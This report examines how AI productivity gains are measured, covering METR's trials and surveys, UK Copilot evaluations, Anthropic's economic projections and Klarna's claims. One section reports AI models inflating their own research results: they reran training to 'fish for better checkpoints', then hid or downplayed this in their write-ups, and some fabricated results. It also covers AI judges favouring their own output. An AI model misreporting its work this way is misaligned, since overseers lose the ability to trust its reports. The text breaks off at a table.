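Converting a speedup on some tasks into a speedup for the whole day requires one more choice, and it's easy to get wrong. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at 4x and four hours in meetings. The four hours of coding produce what would have taken 16 hours without AI, so the day contains 20 hours' worth of work:

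$$\frac{4 \times 4 + 4}{8} = 2.5\text{x}$$

Now suppose that coding took up four of the eight hours before the researcher had AI. At 4x, it takes one hour and the meetings still take four:

$$\frac{8}{4/4 + 4} = 1.6\text{x}$$

Both cases fit the description "AI makes half the work four times faster". In the first, half means half of the hours worked with AI, and in the second it means half of the original hours. More generally, if AI speeds up its tasks by a factor of $k$, and those tasks take a share $p$ of the hours now or took a share $q$ of the hours before, the overall speedup is

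$$pk + (1-p) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{q/k + (1-q)}.$$

The formulas agree when the shares describe the same day. In the first case, coding would have taken 16 of the 20 hours without AI, so $q$ is 80%, and the second formula also gives 2.5x. Putting a share measured one way into the formula for the other gives the wrong result.

Transcripts show how the hours are divided now, so using them naturally gives the 2.5x figure. But that figure assumes the researcher would have wanted all 16 hours of coding done even without AI. If the original workload was four hours of each, the other 12 hours' worth of code is extra output, and the benefit depends on how valuable that code is.

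### AI judges favour their own output

Any method that uses an AI judge also depends on the judge being fair. A judge that is too lenient about failed work will credit AI with hours it did not save. Several recent studies have found that models rate their own output higher than other judges do.

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, accounted for this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in under 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so anonymous grading offers little protection.

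Detailed scoring rules don't solve the problem either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges graded answers against specific criteria. On medical and coding benchmarks, it grew with answer length, perhaps because longer answers are harder to assess. This matters for time savings because the conversations with the largest claimed savings often contain long pieces of work. The bias was also stronger when a judge correctly recognised an answer as its own.

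Using a related model from the same company may not help much. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that can process images as well as text. When judges in a group of Qwen-based models assessed other models in the group, they favored the related model's output in nine of the 12 pairings. The strength of the bias varied, and GPT-4o had relatively little. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling a judge whether an answer is its own or another model's can also bias its verdict, in either direction.

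These studies measured how models rank or grade answers. None tested whether Claude estimates longer human working times for its own conversations, so such a bias in Anthropic's 80% figure is plausible but unproven. Anthropic could test for it by having several companies' models estimate the same conversations. Even a competitor's model might not give an accurate baseline. When METR used OpenAI's GPT-5 to assess work by Anthropic's Claude, GPT-5's estimates were mostly longer than the staff's.

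### Research write-ups that overstate the results

AI models can also inflate a result when they run the experiments and write the report themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently developed and neither model had seen.

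Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but also made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after comparing results at similar training times and leaving out gains that came only from repeated runs.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs. This is the problem of reporting the best of many tries, except that here the AI system chose the best one. According to the records, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

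The write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. They described the techniques in detail but barely mentioned the existing work behind them, even where the models' own reasoning showed the connection. Little in them was directly false, so a reader who checked each sentence might have missed the problem. Epoch AI's researchers had to examine every result themselves.

Some reports have contained made-up results. Buntz (2026) writes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges instances of "fabricating research results" in its documentation for the model.

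AI reviewers can catch some of these problems. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents spent up to six days on research questions from two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' reports. The agents' automated reviews of their own work had already raised many of the same objections, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and kept pursuing unpromising ideas. A developer could still use such reviews to decide which results its staff should check first.

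## When users say how much faster they work

A company can ask users how much time a model saved them, instead of asking the model. Most workplace figures come from self-reports, which are users' own estimates of how much AI has helped them. Users know things a transcript doesn't show, such as how long they spent checking the output. But they do each task only once, with AI or without it, so they have to guess how long the other way would have taken. In 2025, METR tested how accurate those guesses are.

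### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decides which people or tasks get AI. The trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

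Each programmer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20% (a 1.25x speedup). The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (a 0.84x speedup), with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. The economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the specialists predicted 38%, both further off than the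 programmers' own forecast.

The 19% figure is adjusted for task difficulty. On simple averages, the tasks done with AI took 34% longer, but they also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts.

The programmers also reported the measured times themselves, by noting how long they had worked on each task. That is much easier than estimating a saving, because it doesn't require guessing what would have happened without AI, and METR had screen recordings to check the times against. Like Claude in Anthropic's validation, the programmers could rank tasks by length reasonably well. Their forecasts had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, but their estimate of the saving was still inaccurate.

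The recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Even so, 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. One possible reason is that working with AI took less effort and so felt faster, but the programmers' comments on this were mixed.

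The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and in an unusual setting. The programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including these two. They say that AI may have saved a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. In February 2026, METR (2026) judged that programmers had probably become faster with AI since the trial, although its follow-up trial gave unreliable data because many programmers refused to work without AI.

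The gap between belief and measurement is better supported. Even at the bottom of the interval, where AI added only 2% to the programmers' time, their belief that it saved 20% was wrong by 22 percentage points. But the 20% is an average of only 16 answers, and METR knows of no other study that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure. Readers therefore can't correct other surveys by subtracting 39 points.

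### Three times the speed, up to twice the value

In its next survey, conducted between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 people in technical jobs about value as well as speed. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. When METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median answer was 3x.

Three other questions asked about value gain, or how much more useful work respondents produced. One asked how many copies of the respondent, without access to AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The medians for these questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

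An example from METR's note on productivity measures illustrates the difference. An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half making code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still divides the day equally and now finishes four documents and eight code changes.

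The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33x. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5x. The earlier formulas for "half the hours" give these two results for a tool that doubles speed.

If the engineer chooses tasks well and value grows in proportion to hours, the value of a day's work rises by a factor of between 1.33 and 1.5. With AI, the engineer could have produced 1.33 times as much of the old mix of tasks, so they would choose a different mix only if it were at least as valuable. Without AI, the new mix would have taken 12 hours, or 1.5 times the old day. The engineer might have found a better use for those hours, so the new mix is worth at most 1.5 times the old day's work.

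Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, model the general case, in which a person with $T$ hours chooses how many of each task to do. If task $j$ takes $t_j$ hours without AI and $t'_j$ with it, and the person does $x_j$ of them before AI and $x'_j$ after, then

$$\frac{T}{\sum_j t'_j x_j} \;\le\; \text{value gain} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_j t_j x'_j}{T}.$$

The gap between the two limits widens as AI makes one kind of work much faster. In METR's second example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The middle row of this table uses METR's assumption that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes.

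| What the figure compares | Code changes 2x faster | Code changes 5x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old day's work | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| Value produced in a day | 1.41x | 2.24x |
| Time for the new day's work | 1.5x | 3x |

An engineer in the last column could truthfully report working three times as fast while producing 2.24 times the value.

People also take on work they would otherwise have skipped, as METR's staff did in the transcript study. METR imagines someone who spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up anything else, their speedup for the week is

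$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9\text{x}.$$

If the website isn't very useful, the value gain may be close to 1x. METR expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between speed and value in its survey wasn't larger.

The limits can fail when people misjudge how much AI helps. Someone who switches to AI-assisted work because it feels faster may produce less value than before.

### How far to trust METR's survey

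Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, but the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer. METR paid about 70% of the participants, $200 on average, which may have attracted some people who were less interested in the subject.

METR worded two of the value questions so that they should give roughly equivalent answers, but the results differed noticeably. It removed ten of the original 359 responses because they had several signs of poor quality, and only about a third of all responses had no such signs. The most common sign was a breakdown of working time that couldn't add up.

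METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have been more realistic about their own speed, or they may have overcorrected. Their work may also suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

METR also looked at the seven people who claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two more because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew of AI agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The other two gave too little information to judge. This review covers only the most extreme answers, so it doesn't show that the medians are too high.

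Respondents recalled a median value gain of 1.3x for March 2025, put the current gain at 2x on the same question, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. METR points out that the 1.3x is close to the gain programmers perceived in its trial. But that perception was wrong, so the match is weak evidence that the survey is accurate.

METR still recommends surveys because every alternative has weaknesses. Benchmarks can overstate how well AI does on real work, and usage records come from people who chose to use the tool. Trials are expensive and may become more so, because the extra effort of doing tasks without AI grows as the tools improve. Surveys are cheap, reach many kinds of workers, and can cover things that logs don't record. AI companies can also easily run them internally, as Anthropic does with its staff.

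METR advises these companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers. Managers can compare several people's output, but a manager who approved the purchase of an AI tool has a reason to see a benefit.

METR also asked how much of their salary people would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit of an employee's extra output. In a future survey, it would like to take away some people's access for a month, so that exaggerating would have real consequences.

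### What the big workplace surveys counted

Companies and governments have surveyed far more people, usually about how many minutes they save. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) covers staff at firms that buy the company's products. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), from the UK's Government Digital Service, covers civil servants who tried Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The same agency's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) reports on a separate trial of programming tools.

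The Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Work and Pensions also evaluated Copilot themselves, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), respectively.

| Who asked | Who answered | When | Saving that users reported | What the evaluators observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9,000 workers at almost 100 customer firms | Published December 2025 | 40 to 60 minutes per active day | Messages sent and features used |
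| Government Digital Service, Copilot | 7,115 users, from a trial with 20,000 licences | Late 2024 | 26 minutes a day | How many people used Copilot, and in which programs |
| Government Digital Service, coding tools | Users in a trial with 1,900 licences | Three months from July 2024 | 56 minutes per working day | Use of the tools and suggestions accepted |
| Department for Business and Trade | 300 users, from a trial with 1,000 licences | November 2024 | Varied by task | Use of Copilot, and 11 people doing set tasks |
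| Department for Work and Pensions | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | February and March 2025 | 19 minutes a day, after comparison with non-users | No time savings |

In every row, the saving is based on what people told the evaluators. The usage data show that people used the tools, but not how long the work would have taken without them.

The figures aren't all comparable, because OpenAI counts only active days. Someone who saves 50 minutes on each of two active days a week saves an average of 20 minutes per working day. OpenAI found that people who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits (its measure of usage) as those who reported saving nothing. It concludes that the benefits grow as people use AI more intensively. But people who find ChatGPT helpful have more reason to use it, so giving other people more credits might not produce the same savings.

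The Government Digital Service calculated its 26 minutes from multiple-choice answers, which ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It used the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes, which would understate any larger savings. About 36% of licence holders answered. If the others had saved nothing, the average across the 20,000 licences would be about nine minutes. That assumption is extreme, but the people who answered seem to have been keener users. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous month.

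Usage data from the Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the wider trial, allow a rough check. Its staff averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so they would have needed to save about 23 minutes per action to save 26 minutes a day. This is plausible for summarising a long meeting, but not for most emails.

### What happened when evaluators checked

The Department for Business and Trade tested its users' estimates more thoroughly than the Government Digital Service did. Licence holders kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would normally have done the task. The department counted the time spent on a task as a loss if they had discarded the output or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

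| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After removing unused outputs and extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The right-hand column may be too pessimistic, because it treats extra tasks as worthless. An analysis that nobody would have done without Copilot can still be useful. The left-hand column may be too optimistic, because it counts the extra tasks in full.

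The department also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. Another analyst marked the results without knowing who had used AI. Copilot users took 12.6 minutes on average to summarise reports, against 41.6 minutes for the others, and their summaries were better. They also made PowerPoint slides faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the non-users' slides. In Excel, Copilot users took 25 minutes, against 20.6 for the others, and did worse work, even though diary keepers had reported large time savings on data analysis. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results.

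The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. But productivity wasn't one of its main questions, and it had collected little data on the subject. Some interviewees said they had used the time for more valuable work, while others had gone to training sessions or taken a walk at lunchtime.

The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed both users and non-users. After adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day. But it had given the licences to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated, and it hadn't surveyed anyone before the trial, so the users may have differed from the non-users in ways the adjustment missed.

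HMRC, the UK tax authority, avoided part of this problem by allocating 3,000 Copilot licences at random. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, HMRC estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a day, after adjusting for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey. The savings were still self-reported.

Microsoft has run a much larger randomised experiment that doesn't depend on users' estimates of time saved. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Those who used Copilot spent half an hour less a week reading email and finished documents 12% faster. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* summarises a 2026 update with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Across everyone who got access, including those who didn't use it, time spent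 on email fell by about 1.4 hours a week.

That is close to the Department for Work and Pensions' 19 minutes, so self-reports of this size aren't necessarily exaggerated. Microsoft has a financial interest in the result, but random allocation makes it harder for keen users to distort the comparison. The researchers found no clear change in the number or kind of tasks people did, so the experiment is better evidence of time saved than of value gained. People also worked less outside regular hours, which benefits them even if their employer gets no extra output.

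Employers are already making large decisions based on such figures. In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced Copilot for 505,000 health workers, citing a trial with more than 30,000 staff that found savings of 43 minutes a day. The announcement doesn't explain how the trial measured those minutes. If every worker saved 43 minutes, the total would be about 362,000 hours a day, compared with 101,000 at HMRC's 12 minutes.

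## How projections turn savings into forecasts

The total of 362,000 hours a day for the NHS assumes that every worker would save as much as the staff in the trial. It is a projection, meaning a figure calculated for the future or for a whole organisation or economy. Projecting savings for an economy takes more than multiplying by headcount, because AI speeds up some tasks a lot and others not at all.

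### From one task to the whole economy

Economists often add up the gains using Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's share of the economy. For example, a 10% gain in something that makes up 2% of the economy raises total productivity by about 0.2%.

To project labour productivity (output per hour of work), Anthropic weighted each task by its share of all wages, $w_j$, and measured the gain as the logarithm of the speedup:

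$$\text{total gain} = \sum_j w_j \ln\left(\frac{\text{time without AI}_j}{\text{time with AI}_j}\right)$$

Suppose AI speeds up tasks worth 12% of wages by 5x and changes nothing else. The total gain is $0.12 \times \ln 5 = 0.19$, or about 1.9% a year if it arrives over ten years. With a 2x speedup, the gain is $0.12 \times \ln 2 = 0.083$, or about 0.8% a year.

The theorem is reliable for small changes, but a 5x speedup is large. If the economy kept doing the same mix of work, the affected 12 of every 100 hours would shrink to 2.4, and the same work would take 90.4 hours in total. That is a gain of about 10% over the decade, or 1.0% a year instead of 1.9%. The logarithm's higher figure depends on the assumption that people will do much more of the work that AI has made faster, and that the extra output is worth having. METR made the same assumption when it valued its imaginary engineer's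 day at 2.24 times the old one.

### The inputs behind Anthropic's 1.8%

In the November 2025 study that produced the 80% time saving, Anthropic used mostly unmeasured inputs to calculate that AI could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. Growth had averaged 1.8% a year since 2019, so this would double it.

| Input | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and wages in each occupation | US statistics for May 2024 | Measured |
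| Tasks that people bring to Claude | 100,000 conversations | Measured, for Claude's users only |
| Time per task, with and without AI | Claude | Estimated |
| How workers divide their time among tasks | Claude | Estimated |
| Adoption across the whole US economy within ten years | Anthropic | Assumed |
| No change in AI models or in how well people use them | Anthropic | Assumed |
| No gain on tasks missing from the conversations | Anthropic | Assumed |

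To estimate how workers divide their time, Anthropic gave Claude a list of each occupation's tasks and asked how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each. Anthropic then rescaled the answers to fit a whole working week. Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. These shares matter as much as the speedups, since halving a task's share halves its contribution to the total. Anthropic's two validations tested only Claude's estimates of how long tasks take, not its estimates of the shares.

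Overestimating how long tasks take without AI also raises the projected gain. A 5x speedup on work that accounts for about 11% of wages would produce a gain of 1.8% a year for ten years. If Claude's estimates of the time each task takes without AI were double the true times, the true speedup would be 2.5x and the annual gain about 1.0%. The calculation also applies the saving seen in Claude conversations to every instance of a task, which is the mistake METR warned about.

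Anthropic called the figure an exercise based on current usage, not a prediction. Some of its assumptions also lower the result. Workers may well gain on tasks missing from the sample, and models have already improved. Anthropic suggested that the figure could be roughly a lower bound as models progress, though uneven adoption might reduce short-term gains.

### The January 2026 revision

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the calculation with Appel and colleagues' million conversations from its Claude.ai chat service and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. It also responded to criticisms that Claude sometimes fails and that some parts of a job can't be sped up. The table shows how many percentage points AI would add to annual growth.

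| What the calculation assumes | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks save no time | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest of the job | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both of the above | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Workers easily shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The third row covers jobs like teaching, where AI can speed up lesson planning but classroom hours stay the same. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that is low when one kind of work can't easily replace another. It is 1 in the original method, 0.5 in the third and fourth rows, and 1.5 in the last row.

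The correction for failures may be too small. Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate, which counts a failure as no gain, although the user has lost the time spent on the attempt. In the example with 12% of wages and a 5x speedup, Claude's estimate of its own success rate, 67%, lowers the annual gain from 1.9% to 1.3% under Anthropic's method. If workers redo the failed third from scratch, the average task takes 53% of its original time (20% for the attempt with AI plus 33% for the redone work), and the annual gain is only 0.8%. Anthropic's method makes more sense if workers use AI only on the parts of a task where it succeeds.

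The 1.8 in the first row also confirms the original result less strongly than it appears to. A larger sample contains more rare tasks, so Anthropic had to decide how often a task must appear to be counted. It chose 200 times in a million conversations because that cut-off reproduced the earlier 1.8. The choice is defensible, since privacy rules had imposed a similar cut-off of 15 in 100,000 on the first sample. But if Anthropic had counted every task that appeared at least 15 times in the million, the result would have been about 5 points a year.

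Anthropic published this alternative in a footnote and gave the lower figures of 1.2 and 1.0 in its summary of the revision. It also repeated there that more powerful models or more sophisticated use could make the number much higher, and noted that it had released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, since collecting the data.

### Other answers from the same theorem

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, used a version of Hulten's theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* to project that AI would raise total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. In June 2026 he still expected only about 0.55%, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's original figure converts to about 1.1% a year on this measure, so its projection for the decade is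 about 20 times Acemoglu's.

Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their different savings per task. Acemoglu expects companies to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term. To get 0.55% from those tasks, the average cost saving on each must be about 11%. Anthropic's figure implies roughly twice as large a share of work, with a saving of 80% of the time each task takes. Acemoglu argues that research on AI and productivity has concentrated on easy, well-defined tasks, and that the cost of fitting AI into a business can cancel out a modest gain.

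*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) started from experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed by 8%. The paper extrapolated this trend to project an average productivity boost of 175% per task and a gain of about 20% for the economy over ten years.

That result seems to depend on how the boost is combined with the share of work affected. The calculation appears to multiply the two directly, since 11.4% of 175% is about 20%. A 175% boost is a 2.75x speedup, so Anthropic's logarithm would give $0.114 \times \ln 2.75$, or about 11.5%, for the same share. Multiplying the share by the 64% time saving would give about 7%.

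Researchers at Anthropic's own institute have since published scenarios instead of a single figure. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three, in which US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and attach no probabilities to them. The lowest is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, and the middle one is in line with several forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, the value at which the January revision gave less than one point a year. Their higher scenarios depend on AI taking over much more work.

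### What finance chiefs reported

Surveys of executives start from whole companies instead of tasks. Researchers at Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026).

They measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. First, they asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker. Second, they asked how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, and subtracted the change in employees from the change in revenue. If AI raised revenue by 2% and reduced staff by 1%, the implied productivity gain is 3%.

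| Average productivity gain from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and staff numbers | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The perceived gain for 2025 was three times the implied one. The same executives supplied both numbers and had to estimate how much of any change in revenue was due to AI, so the implied gain isn't quite hard data either. At least half of the companies had no gain in 2025 on either measure.

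Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay before better work brings in more revenue. In all four sectors studied, the gains that executives reported for 2025 roughly match the gains implied for 2026, which fits this explanation. But the 2026 figures were executives' expectations, so the match could also reflect optimism. In the May 2026 revision, Baslandze and colleagues add that employees may work faster on some tasks while still spending a lot of time learning and experimenting.

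The gap has other possible causes. A company that passes its savings on through lower prices may see no increase in revenue. Executives may overestimate the benefit, as the programmers in METR's trial did. Revenue can also overstate the gain to the economy. The implied gains were most closely associated with companies that invested in AI to improve products or reach customers, and when a company wins customers from a rival, the rival loses revenue.

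The survey also casts doubt on Acemoglu's low forecast. After removing the effect of extra equipment and other capital, Baslandze and colleagues put the implied gain in total factor productivity at 0.5% for 2025 alone, nearly as much as Acemoglu expects in a decade. Their measure is based on revenue, so it can include price increases, but if the executives are even roughly right, his forecast is too low.

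Another survey found smaller effects so far. Princeton (2026), in notes on a talk by the economist Nick Bloom, reports that 91% of executives had seen no effect on productivity in the previous three years. The executives surveyed estimated on average that AI had raised sales by 0.24% in total, and they expected 2.25% over the next three years, more than nine times as much. Their general sales forecasts have been close to actual results, but that doesn't guarantee that they can accurately forecast AI's effect on sales.

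### The UK government's £45 billion

In January 2025, the UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated that fully digitising public services could bring savings and productivity benefits of more than £45 billion a year. The government has cited this figure when announcing AI tools, but the figure also covers ordinary digitisation, such as replacing paper forms and phone calls with online services. Because the estimate is for a fully digitised public sector, it is closer to a ceiling than to a forecast for any particular year.

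A rough calculation shows how ambitious the £45 billion projection is. The UK public sector employs about six million people, so the saving would be £7,500 for each of them. If an average employee costs £50,000 a year (an assumption for this example), that is 15% of their time, or 67 minutes of a 7.4-hour day. Civil servants in the government's Copilot trial reported saving 26 minutes a day. If every public employee saved that much, including nurses and teachers who spend little of the day at a computer, the time would be worth about £18 billion. At HMRC's estimate of 12 minutes, it would be worth about £8 billion.

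The comparison is incomplete, because digitisation can also reduce fraud and other costs besides staff time, and newer tools may save more than Copilot did in 2024. But saved minutes reduce spending only if an employer needs fewer staff or pays for less overtime.

In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee questioned whether the government was ready to make such savings, warning that old technology and poor data were putting the use of AI in the public sector at risk. An estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated in 2024. Replacing them will cost money, so any net saving will be smaller than the gross saving.

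### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In its first month, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before. The company projected that the assistant would improve its 2024 profit by $40 million.

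Klarna converted a count of 2.3 million chats into the work of 700 agents. At 11 minutes each, those chats would take about 422,000 hours. That would require about 2,600 agents if each worked 160 hours a month and handled one chat at a time. Klarna's lower figure is plausible if agents handle nearly four chats at once, or if much of the 11 minutes was waiting. The assistant probably also got the easier questions, in which case an average time for all chats would overstate the work it replaced.

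In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. It kept the assistant, though many readers took the news as proof that the original claim had been false. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

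By Klarna's own figures, the assistant's workload kept growing. The early claim about quality held up less well. Ratings given after a chat may not show how many customers gave up or wanted to speak to a person, and one month was too short to measure whether poor service would drive customers away. Klarna's later figures don't settle the question either, because the company again did its own conversion of chats into a number of agents and a dollar amount.

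### What makes a projection usable as evidence

A projection is useful as evidence only if later events could show that it was wrong. Anthropic's 1.8% is difficult to test because it assumes that models never improve and that the whole economy adopts them. Better models could explain productivity growth above the projection, and incomplete adoption could explain growth below it. But Anthropic did state its inputs, so a critic can replace one and recalculate. Researchers could also check some inputs directly, for example by comparing Claude's estimates of how workers spend their time with diaries the workers keep.

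A single number also needs a range that covers the main assumptions. Anthropic's revised estimate ranges from 0.6 to 2.6 points a year, or up to about 5 with the other cut-off for rare tasks. Aghion and Bunel, whose work Baslandze and colleagues cite, used a framework similar to Acemoglu's and estimated between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year. A range this wide doesn't help much in setting a budget, but it shows why readers shouldn't rely on the midpoint.

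The projection also needs a date and an outcome that somebody will measure. National productivity statistics are an obvious choice for an economy-wide claim, but they also include the effects of everything else in the economy. Fortune (2026) reported in February an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He saw this as a sign that earlier investment in AI was starting to pay off, but cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives the official 2025 figure, revised in November 2026, as 2.3%, though the two numbers may not measure exactly the same thing.

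Productivity has since grown at about its usual recent rate, rising 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), compared with an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019. One year's figure can't show how much of that growth came from AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so a gap of that size is weak evidence of an AI boom.

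A company can choose a narrower outcome that is easier to test. Before introducing an AI assistant, the company could predict that the cost per resolved enquiry will fall by 20% to 30% within a year, with no increase in repeat contacts, and commit to publishing the result even if the prediction fails. It would also need a comparison group, such as a region that gets the assistant later, to separate the assistant's effect from other changes.

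The finance chiefs' survey already does part of such a check, because its researchers compare executives' sales forecasts with their companies' actual sales a year later. The two have been close. The executives' predictions for 2026 also imply a 1.8% productivity gain from AI. Asking them the same questions about 2026 after the year ends would show whether the revenue arrived late, as the researchers suggest, or the executives had expected too much.

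## Measuring without the developer's figures

Outsiders can measure AI's effects without a developer's figures. The most direct way is a randomised trial, because the people or tasks without AI provide a measured baseline instead of an estimated one. But a trial needs people willing to work without AI, and METR had trouble finding them for the follow-up to its early-2025 trial.

### When programmers won't work without AI

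METR began the follow-up in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source programmers. As before, the programmers listed their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial covered more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
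| Follow-up, new programmers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

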